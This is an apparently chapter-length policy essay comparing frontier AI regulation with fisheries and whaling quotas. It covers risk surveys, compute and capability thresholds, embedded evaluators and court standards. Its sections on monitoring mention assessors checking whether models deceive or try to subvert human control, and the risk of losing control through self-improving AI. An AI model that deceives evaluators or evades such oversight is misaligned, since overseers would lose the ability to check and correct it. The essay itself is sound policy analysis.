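The hardest case for a shared definition of danger is a powerful model that never leaves the laboratory. Someone who fears misuse by outsiders would worry only that it might be stolen. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can do little harm until people deploy it widely. Kaplan thinks a model could do the most harm inside the laboratory, by helping to build a successor that its developers don't understand. A law that required tests only before release would satisfy people who hold the first two views but miss the danger Kaplan describes. A compute threshold would cover the model if its training run was large enough, but wouldn't show how the company used it.

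### How far experts disagree about the risk

Experts disagree about the size of the danger as well as its nature, which makes it harder for legislators to decide how strict to be. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers on this question, with 2,778 participants, about 15% of those invited. One version of the question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for the 1,321 people who answered that version. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The share of respondents who put the risk above 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the question's wording.

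The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. Before the Harvard event began, its audience gave an average of 50.5%, probably in large part because people who were already worried chose to attend. At the other extreme, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that 11% of the machine-learning researchers in a 2019 survey were certain that human-level AI would have a good outcome. The survey's median respondent put the chance of extinction at 2%.

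Forecasting tournaments try to improve estimates by having people explain them and argue with each other. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. The medians differed by a factor of about eight, far more than two assessments of the same fish stock usually do.

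Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such estimates have no real foundation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophes. This is a strong objection to using 5% or 0.38% in a law, but a weaker one to estimating the risk of ordinary cyberattacks, because there are many past cases to study.

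The surveys would be of limited use to a regulator even if the respondents agreed. Their questions cover AI as a whole, whereas a reference point depends on how the risk changes as models become more capable. A regulator who knew that the total risk was 5% still wouldn't know whether most of it begins at today's level of capability or far above it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is probably AI's closest equivalent to ICES as a source of scientific advice. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report finds that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary greatly, and that some consider it implausible. ICES can give ministers a figure in tonnes because its scientists are estimating the same thing,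 even when they disagree.

### Deriving a limit from an acceptable risk

One way to choose a limit is to decide first how much risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define a risk threshold as the maximum acceptable combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. A regulator would set this threshold, model how AI could lead to the harm, and then set a capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk exceeded the risk threshold.

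American fishery councils already do something similar when they choose an acceptable chance of overfishing and calculate an allowable catch from it. Other industries also have risk thresholds. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

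People who disagree about AI models might still agree on how many deaths they would tolerate. An agreed limit on deaths would let regulators compare cyberattacks with biological weapons, and would prevent a company from deciding what was acceptable after seeing its own results. But regulators have not agreed on such figures even for familiar dangers. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years.

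The step from an acceptable risk to a capability limit is harder still. Suppose a legislature decides that AI may raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack by at most 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. If 20 groups attempt an attack each year, a model may increase each group's chance of success by at most

0.0001 ÷ 20 = 0.000005

or one in 200,000. If only two groups attempt it, the permitted increase is one in 20,000. The capability limit therefore changes tenfold with the number of terrorist groups, which no test of the model can measure.

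Evaluators also could not directly confirm a success rate below one in 200,000. To be 95% confident of it, they would need about 600,000 attempts without a success, and the largest public laboratory trial had 153 participants. They could instead divide an attack into stages and estimate each one. Koessler and colleagues mention five stages, from the idea to the release of the weapon, and suggest giving them to separate assessors so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate. But if every assessor's estimate were too low by a factor of two, the product would be too low by a factor of 32 (2^5).

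Researchers have tried this for cyberattacks, where the evidence is better. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to turn results on the hacking benchmark Cybench into probabilities. In their illustration, an expert who learns that a model has solved a particular task raises by 5% the estimated chance that an attacker will succeed in creating malware.

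A larger project followed, described by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modeled nine kinds of attack with a formula of this form:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Nine experts estimated these factors for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, assuming that attackers had AI able to solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance of success. Their disagreement about those two factors also grew as the tasks got harder, which is a problem because a limit on frontier models would apply to models that can solve the hardest tasks. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked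 that figure.

For the other kinds of attack, the team used language models in place of human experts. When it compared the two on ransomware, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, sometimes more than ten times as large. By the models' estimates, AI had raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

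Their work is still useful because it shows which numbers people disagree about. A government could investigate how many ransomware gangs there are, which is a more manageable question than whether AI is dangerous, and it may already have intelligence that AI companies lack. The same formula would be much harder to fill in for loss of control, because the "attacker" is the AI system and nobody has a record of past cases.

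A risk threshold also needs a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers choose different ones. If a company compares its new model with a world that already contains its competitors' models, it can nearly always report a small increase in risk. Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and each release adds 0.01 percentage points of risk. Every release meets the limit in the earlier example, but the 20 releases together add 0.2 points a year. Fisheries avoid this by limiting the total catch before dividing it among boats. An AI regulator would need a limit on the total risk from all developers, and some way to divide it among them.

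Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds without determining them. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because evaluators can measure capabilities more reliably than risk. This is sensible advice for a company choosing its own precautions, but it is less helpful to a regulator who has to defend a particular limit in court. The regulator could use a risk estimate to explain why the limit exists, but not to show that it should be at 30% on some test instead of 60%.

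### Agreeing on a limit for different reasons

People can accept the same limit for different reasons. A conservationist who wants more food for seals and a boat owner who wants lower costs can both support a fishing rate below F_MSY. American officials first adopted MSY partly to protect their own fleets, and later generations kept it for other reasons.

A ban on AI systems that design and train their successors with no human involvement is at least one promising candidate for this kind of agreement. Kaplan wants to prevent such systems because nobody can yet be sure they would do what people want. Narayanan doubts that self-improvement would produce superintelligence, but thinks it could weaken human control. He calls this closed loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or harm thresholds. In a passage Narayanan quotes, OpenAI says "we should not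 pursue it unless and until it can be done safely".

A ban of this kind also avoids much of the trouble with reference points, because the permitted amount is zero and nobody has to find the peak of a curve. But somebody would still have to define human involvement. Narayanan wants enough points in the process where people can oversee it, without requiring them to approve every task. A company could claim to comply by keeping one employee who approved each new model without understanding it. Anthropic's published chart of its research put the highest level of automation at 0%, although Narayanan thinks this level refers to single tasks rather than a whole loop. A regulator would have to settle such definitions before the parties could tell whether they had agreed to the same thing.

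Agreement of this kind works best when every party wants the measured quantity to move in the same direction. It fails for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Someone worried about terrorists or loss of control may want to prohibit the most capable open models. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage open releases, because they fear that restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone dependent on the same vulnerable systems. There is no limit on open models that would satisfy both sides, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves doubt that compromise would work here.

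They propose starting with policies that would help no matter which side is right, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early-warning systems. The parties could probably agree on these soon, and the results would improve the evidence for any later limit. But none of them restricts what a developer may build.

Even when everyone accepts a limit, their agreement can break down once somebody wants to change it. If researchers found a reliable way to supervise self-improving AI, OpenAI would have a reason to lift the ban, while someone who cared mainly about democratic control might want to keep it. If a rival state ignored the ban, the people who feared that state most would be the first to want to abandon the ban. Fisheries negotiators have such quarrels too, but they can at least use a new survey to check whether the stock is recovering. Parties to an AI limit who feared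 different things would look for different evidence that it was working.

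## Who measures, and whether a limit would have legal force

An AI developer that objects to a limit can dispute the number or whoever measured it. Fisheries agencies weaken the second objection by collecting much of the evidence themselves. NOAA, for example, has its own research ships. In the North Sea, several countries follow a common survey design, and ships from two of them normally trawl each square of the grid. A minister who distrusts one country's hauls can therefore compare them with another country's from the same square.

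The fishing industry still has considerable influence, since crews supply the catch records and fishers sit on the American councils. But no fleet owns the survey or decides which results to publish. In AI, an outside evaluator usually works on the developer's computers, and only with the developer's permission. This makes it hard to satisfy the fifth premise, that the parties accept whoever does the measuring.

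### Evaluators inside AI companies

METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic is probably the closest look any outsider has had at a frontier developer's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR staff also saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and unreleased models, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

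METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which gives 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

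Outsiders can argue about those figures, but they can't see most of what persuaded METR. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it shows.

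In November the chair of a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on the company. White (2026), replying for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said the company couldn't give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the unredacted version.

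Anthropic has a better reason for secrecy than a fishing company would. It told METR that the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster. If that is true, publishing the evidence for a slowdown might speed up the AI development that regulators wanted to slow.

The access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts that outsiders would otherwise have missed. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The wording mattered because doubling the pace of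 progress is one of Anthropic's own capability thresholds.

An earlier review shows that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic. In February the company had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small to support much of a conclusion and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of later evidence. Fisheries reviewers treat weak assessments in much the same way.

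Six METR researchers now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, including customer data and details of its model architectures. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified. These terms are narrower than the right to redact anything non-public, but they might still cover much of what Anthropic removed from the October assessment.

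Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could withdraw all of METR's authority at any time. The May review partly answers the doubts about independence. The objection about Anthropic's power over METR remains unanswered, because a bank can't dismiss its examiner and a fleet can't cancel NOAA's survey.

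OpenAI offers less. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior. Under Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can't publish results about such models, which are the ones that worry Kaplan most, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

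Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for a longer period, four months, to find out whether models try to subvert human control. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. One limit is that if employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contact the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who complains that none of the four groups can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

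Anthropic also wants other companies to publish figures like its own on AI-led research, oversight of agents and use of computing power. It calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). For now Anthropic calculates all its figures itself, but it plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

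| Arrangement | What outsiders can learn | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October assessment of Anthropic | METR's conclusions, the trend in the index, and where the redactions are | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | METR's view of risks, incidents and safety practices | Anything in the agreed secret categories |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well some of OpenAI's tests work on released models | Results for internal models |
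| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, within an agreed scope | Whatever lies outside that scope |
| Anthropic's public metrics | The company's own figures | The figures, until somebody checks them |

Better access alone wouldn't be enough to support a limit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), an insider who works at METR, objects that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before there is much to verify. Companies don't make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. In fisheries, by contrast, a reviewer can ask whether a scientist estimated biomass properly because both know what biomass is.

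### A voluntary accord and a proposed law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control, in which a company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and an independent board committee oversees all of it.

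The accord creates no new legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". It also sets no level of capability, loss or compute at which a company must stop, so an auditor could find that every control worked as intended even if the model should not have been trained.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Anthropic has since written in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments need to do more.

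Amodei outlined a law in November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing, admit evaluators, and wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training, which would make the limit coercive. White says the plan includes "a speed limit on recursive self-improvement", meaning a limit on how fast AI builds better AI.

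Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that large companies ask for rules because the rules will hurt their rivals more. It deserves to be taken seriously because the companies know far more than any official and would supply many of the experts. But whether a rule would favor large companies depends on its design. Costly paperwork for every developer would favor the richest ones, and a permanent ceiling would protect whoever was already above it. A rule that made only the leaders wait would help the companies behind them, so a leader that lobbied for one would probably be worried about something other than its rivals.

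Fisheries have dealt with industry influence for decades. American law forbids fishery councils to set catch limits above their scientists' recommendation, which makes that influence less dangerous because somebody outside the industry sets the maximum.

### Why companies can't simply agree on a limit

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on 18 September, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

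American antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to produce less, and good intentions are a poor defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

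The law distinguishes between companies agreeing to a restriction and asking the government to impose one. They may generally lobby together for a rule, even one that hurts competition. It also matters whether companies act separately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that laboratories could adopt "individually", a word that seems chosen for legal reasons. But the subscribers' case rests on public statements, so a court might have to decide when several companies that announce the same limit have in effect made an agreement.

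Four companies that caught Pacific whiting faced a similar problem in 1997, when they wanted to divide their share of the quota among themselves instead of racing for it. The Justice Department said it didn't intend to object. Regulators had already fixed the total catch, so the agreement couldn't reduce it. AI companies have no such total, but if Congress set one, they could probably cooperate more freely on how to stay within it. This seems a better argument for a coercive limit than for an antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption in November, though most welcomed guidance from regulators.

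### Checking another country's training runs

A government can send inspectors to its own companies, but it has much less evidence about what a rival state is training.

A foreign government could start by looking for the electricity that large training runs use. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 29 days could take 100,000 H100 chips, which need roughly 140 megawatts, including the power for servers and cooling. The government could probably find a site that uses that much power from satellite pictures and equipment purchases. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in about a month could take only a thousand chips, which need 1.4 megawatts and wouldn't stand out in any city.

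Even at the large site, satellites would show the building and not the work. In a year those chips could perform

4 × 10^19 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 operations

The owner of the computing hardware might have used it for one training run far above a limit of 10^26 operations, for a dozen runs at about the limit, or only to answer customers' questions. An outside observer learns only the most training a country could have done.

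In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check how developers train their models. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check the chips' records against the developer's. They would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could train on hidden chips. The scheme is sensible, but it requires rival countries to accept foreign inspectors and to trust the hardware that makes the records.

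Loss and capability would be harder to verify than compute. An inspector who measured a model's loss would need proof that the country had provided its best model and not an older one. A test of hacking ability might also give the inspectors a working attack. American and British government institutes have tested models together, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but the two countries are allies and the developer had agreed.

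Whaling shows the risk of relying on what governments report. Over several decades, Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 more whales than the Soviet Union declared to the International Whaling Commission, whose scientists used the false figures. The practice largely ended after 1972, when governments began placing foreign observers on whaling ships. A training run would be easier to hide than whaling, which involved large animals and ships that were at sea for months.

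### What a court asks of a fishery limit

The Magnuson-Stevens Act requires conservation measures to be based on "the best scientific information available". An agency can meet this standard with poor evidence if nobody has better. Judges usually leave technical choices to the agency's scientists, and mostly ask whether the agency considered the important evidence and explained how it used that evidence to set the limit.

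In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court rejected a summer flounder quota that had at most an 18% chance of meeting its own conservation target. Relying mainly on the duty to prevent overfishing, the court required a chance of at least 50%, the figure that federal guidelines now use. Neither side disputed the scientists' estimates, and the agency lost because it had ignored what they implied.

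*Midwater Trawlers Cooperative v. Department of Commerce* (2002) concerned the share of Pacific whiting that the government had given to the Makah, a Native American tribe. The appeals court found that the share had come from a political compromise with no scientific explanation, and sent it back to the agency. The agency supplied an explanation, and two years later the court upheld the allocation.

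The case most relevant to AI concerns anchovies off California, where the government had set a fixed catch limit of 25,000 tonnes a year using research from decades earlier. Newer evidence suggested that the whole stock might recently have shrunk to about that size. The conservation group Oceana sued, and a federal court threw out the limit in 2018 and its replacement in 2020.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishers challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers on their boats. The Supreme Court used the case to end courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Courts would still give an AI regulator some deference on scientific questions, but Congress would have to say clearly that the regulator could set a limit and make companies pay for the measuring.

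### Whether an AI measure would survive

Suppose a law told an agency to limit AI development using the best scientific information available. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would meet that standard well on measurement but poorly on justification, because Hooker found that nobody had explained the choice of number. If the agency kept a figure from 2023 after Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it, it would be in much the same position as the agency that kept the old anchovy limit.

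A loss limit has the opposite problem, because the newest evidence is fairly good and counts against it. To challenge the limit, a company's lawyer would need to cite only Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3, in which the limit stops the weaker model and allows the stronger one. The agency would probably have to answer that it used loss together with other measures.

Limits based on evaluations would have the best chance in court, at least for hacking. A working exploit is easy to connect with harm, and a judge can understand it without a scaling law. Limits based on biology evaluations would be harder to defend because benchmarks and the laboratory trial support different conclusions, but courts often let an agency choose between conflicting studies if it gives its reasons. The agency would also have to specify the test in advance. It could publish the method but keep the questions secret,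 as examiners do, so that developers couldn't train on them.

Redaction could defeat any of the three. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), an appeals court objected to rules based on data that was, to a critical degree, "known only to the agency". An official who set a limit using the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment would have to disclose enough of it for other companies to challenge. Fisheries agencies protect individual boats' data by publishing combined figures, normally from at least three boats. There are so few frontier AI developers that a combined figure could reveal a lot about each. A court could let the opposing lawyers read the evidence under a confidentiality order, but that would do little to persuade the public.

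### A conventional number, like a speed limit

A legislature could avoid much of this by writing the number into the law itself, because courts ask much less of a legislature than of an agency. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the classic reason in a 1928 dissent, arguing that when a line is necessary but logic can't place it exactly, judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". Either 10^25 or 10^26 would probably meet that standard.

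Speed limits work this way. Congress imposed a national limit of 55 miles an hour in 1974 mainly to save fuel, not because it thought driving became dangerous just above that speed. The limit was acceptable because driving faster is more dangerous in any car and police can measure speed to within a mile or two an hour.

Compute resembles speed in the second respect but only partly in the first. A car at 55 mph does about as much damage in a crash as it did in 1974, but a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today is far more capable than one trained with the same amount three years ago. A conventional compute limit would therefore need frequent changes, which are hard to make if only a legislature can change the number. An agency could revise it faster, as the European Commission can, but a company could then challenge the revision in court.

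Amodei's speed limit would apply to progress, which is closer to the danger but much harder to measure. Suppose the law forbade progress at more than twice the old rate. METR's estimate from the index was 1.9 times the old rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. If that range is treated roughly as a probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic would be within the limit under the 50% standard from the flounder case but not under a stricter one, and a penalty based on such an uncertain estimate would be easy to challenge.

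## Setting limits when the measure is uncertain

A regulator with a poor measure can still do fairly well by choosing a rule that works even when the measure is wrong. Fisheries scientists have designed such rules since the 1980s, when South Africa began testing its anchovy quotas on simulated fish populations before applying them. This method, called management strategy evaluation, is relevant to the sixth premise, that somebody notices errors and corrects them in time, because a good rule allows for errors before anyone notices them.

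### Testing rules on simulated fish

The usual guide to the method comes from Punt, Butterworth and colleagues (2014), in *Management strategy evaluation*. Scientists test the survey, the analysis and the harvest control rule together, in roughly these steps:

1. Managers say what they want, such as large catches, steady catches and a low chance of collapse, and scientists turn these goals into quantities they can calculate.
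2. Scientists build many versions of the stock, called operating models. One version might breed quickly and another slowly, but each has to be consistent with the real data.
3. A computer generates the survey results that each simulated stock would produce, with realistic errors added.
4. The candidate rule sets a catch from those results alone. The simulated fleet takes its catch, perhaps exceeding the quota, the stock grows or shrinks, and the next survey follows. This goes on for decades.
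5. Managers compare the rules across all the operating models and keep one that avoids collapse in most of them without giving up too much catch.

If scientists had tested the rule from the earlier example with assessments that were always 50% too high, the simulated recovery would have stalled at about 308,000 tonnes. They could then have rejected the rule before applying it to a real stock.

An evaluation can be small. *An evaluation of a harvest control rule*, by Kell, De Bruyn and Mosqueira, used two versions of the Atlantic yellowfin tuna stock, two levels of data quality and two rules. But Punt and colleagues warn that a badly conducted evaluation can be less useful than an ordinary assessment with some ad hoc advice. They recommend checking that the simulated assessments are as inaccurate as real ones have been. They also want managers to agree beforehand which exceptional circumstances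 would allow them to override the rule.

### The whaling procedure

In the early 1980s the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted to pause commercial whaling. One reason, according to Hammond and Donovan, was that scientists couldn't calculate safe catch limits with the methods they had. They couldn't find those limits by trial and error either, because the effect of a bad quota on a whale population can take decades to appear.

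Five teams proposed new procedures, and the IWC's scientists tested them on simulated whale populations. In some trials, whalers had killed twice as many whales as they reported. In others, surveys overcounted the whales by 50%, or an epidemic killed half the population. According to the Norwegian Computing Center's *Documentation of CLA*, the IWC chose the biologist Justin Cooke's procedure in 1991. It is now called the Catch Limit Algorithm.

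The algorithm needs only past catches and survey estimates of abundance, with their margins of error. It fits a simple population model, calculates a range of plausible catch limits and picks one a little below the middle. An imprecise survey widens the range, which tends to lower the limit. If the stock seems to be below 54% of its unfished size, the limit is zero. If eight years pass without a new survey, the limit shrinks every year until it reaches zero, so a whaling country can't gain by skipping surveys.

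The International Whaling Commission (IWC) agreed in 1998 that the calculated limit was a total, from which managers must subtract whales killed by ships, fishing nets and countries outside the IWC.

Passing the trials shows only that a rule works in the situations somebody thought to simulate. Most of the original trials assumed a single population, or two that didn't mix, and none compared different rates of movement between populations, as Martien, Gregovich and Punt point out in *Defining the appropriate ‘Unit-To-Conserve’ under the International Whaling Commission’s Revised Management Procedure*. The scientists had also tuned the algorithm on 100-year simulations. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2008), in *A note on tuning the Catch Limit Algorithm for commercial baleen whaling*, found that it settles so slowly that 300-year simulations would be better.

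Norway uses the algorithm for its minke whaling, according to *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006). The IWC's version has a target of 72% of the stock's unfished size, while the Norwegian government chose 60%, which allows larger catches. A government can use simulations to estimate what it would give up under each target, but it still has to choose between them.

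### Margins that widen with uncertainty

The United States limits how many marine mammals fishing fleets may kill by accident, using another rule that scientists tested in simulations. Palka, in *Incorporating Uncertainty into Marine Mammal Management*, discusses it alongside the whaling algorithm. The formula is

limit = N_min × ½R_max × F_r

N_min is a deliberately low estimate of the population, which the true number should exceed about 80% of the time. R_max is the population's maximum growth rate, usually assumed to be 4% a year for whales and dolphins. F_r is a safety factor of at most 1.

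Suppose a survey estimates 10,000 dolphins and F_r is 0.5. If the survey's standard error is 20%, N_min is about 8,500 and the limit is 85 dolphins a year. If the standard error is 80%, N_min is about 5,500 and the limit is 55. The fleet therefore has a reason to want better surveys. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to admit evaluators, since better evidence would raise their limit.

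For stocks with little data, managers can set catch limits without estimating stock size. For about a decade, ICES based its advice for many such stocks on the trend in a survey index. It divided the index's average over the last two years by its average over the three years before, then multiplied the previous catch advice by this ratio, limiting each change to 20%. If the average fell from 120 to 90, the ratio was 0.75, but the advice fell by 20% instead of 25%. In 2022, ICES began replacing this rule with others that had done better in simulations.

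A rule based on trends has some appeal for AI because ErnestScribbler found METR's doubling times much more robust than its time horizons. But a regulator can't use such a rule to judge how close the danger is.

### A small worked rule for AI

An AI version of this method would simulate developers instead of fish. Its operating models would describe how fast capability grows, how much AI speeds up its own development, how much tests understate an AI system's ability, how companies adapt to the rule, and how long officials take to act.

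A much simpler case is enough to show how large a margin might have to be. Suppose a legislature wants to halt development before any model has a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of skilled work. The number is arbitrary. Tests may understate the true horizon by a factor of e, the horizon doubles every d months, and t months pass between the measurement and an effective stop. The law then has to order a stop when the measured horizon reaches

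160 ÷ (e × 2^(t/d)) hours

The value of e can be 2.3, ErnestScribbler's figure for a systematic error in METR's time horizons. METR's long-run trend gives a doubling time of seven months, but 3.5 months is also worth trying because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

| Delay before the stop takes effect | Stop value if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Stop value if it doubles every 3.5 months |
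|---|---|---|
| None | 70 hours | 70 hours |
| 1 month | 63 hours | 57 hours |
| 5 months | 42 hours | 26 hours |
| 12 months | 21 hours | 6.5 hours |

A larger error lowers every stop value in proportion, so doubling e would halve them all. Delay also lowers the stop values, and does so more when progress is faster. A five-month wait, like the mackerel fishery's for its new quota, divides the stop value by 1.6 at the slower rate and by 2.7 at the faster one. The time between tests also counts as delay, because a model can cross the line the day after evaluators finish.

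In practice a regulator wouldn't know e or d, so the next step is to test several stop values under several sets of assumptions. The table assumes a delay of five months and gives the true horizon when development stops. The last row uses an error of 5 because the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was about five times the central estimate.

| Possible world | Stop at a measured 80 hours | Stop at 40 hours | Stop at 20 hours |
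|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tests, doubling every 7 months | 131 | 66 | 33 |
| Tests 2.3 times too low, doubling every 7 months | 302 | 151 | 75 |
| Tests 2.3 times too low, doubling every 3.5 months | 495 | 248 | 124 |
| Tests 5 times too low, doubling every 3.5 months | 1,077 | 538 | 269 |

Stopping at 80 hours keeps the true horizon below 160 in one of the four worlds, stopping at 40 does so in two, and stopping at 20 does so in three. To keep it below 160 in all four, the law would have to halt development at about 12 hours, the estimated horizon of a model that Anthropic released in February 2026. But a low limit could also halt development earlier than necessary. In the first world, the 20-hour rule would do so 16 months before the true horizon reached 160 hours.

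The most doubtful assumption, common to all four worlds, is that 160 hours is the right limit. If the danger might begin at 16 hours, every stop value would have to be ten times lower.

Two critics of current policy use driving analogies that correspond to different parts of this calculation. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, imagines a driver who knows where a cliff is but finds that the brakes work more slowly than expected, which is an error in t. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) describes a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who has no idea where the edge is and ought to stop the car. A wider margin is a good answer to Westover's problem, but nobody can say how wide it should be for Häggström's.

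By this kind of arithmetic, the safety margin in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy was thin. The policy allowed for a sixfold increase in scale between tests. If training runs grow fourfold a year and methods become six times as efficient each year, the combined growth is 24-fold a year, and a sixfold margin lasts less than seven months. That leaves no room for errors in the tests. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger precautions before the critical level, have a similar weakness. They help only if the company can act before models get from the tracked level to the critical one.

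### Waiting periods

Some proposals don't depend on estimating how close the danger is. Amodei proposes that companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Under his proposal, a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

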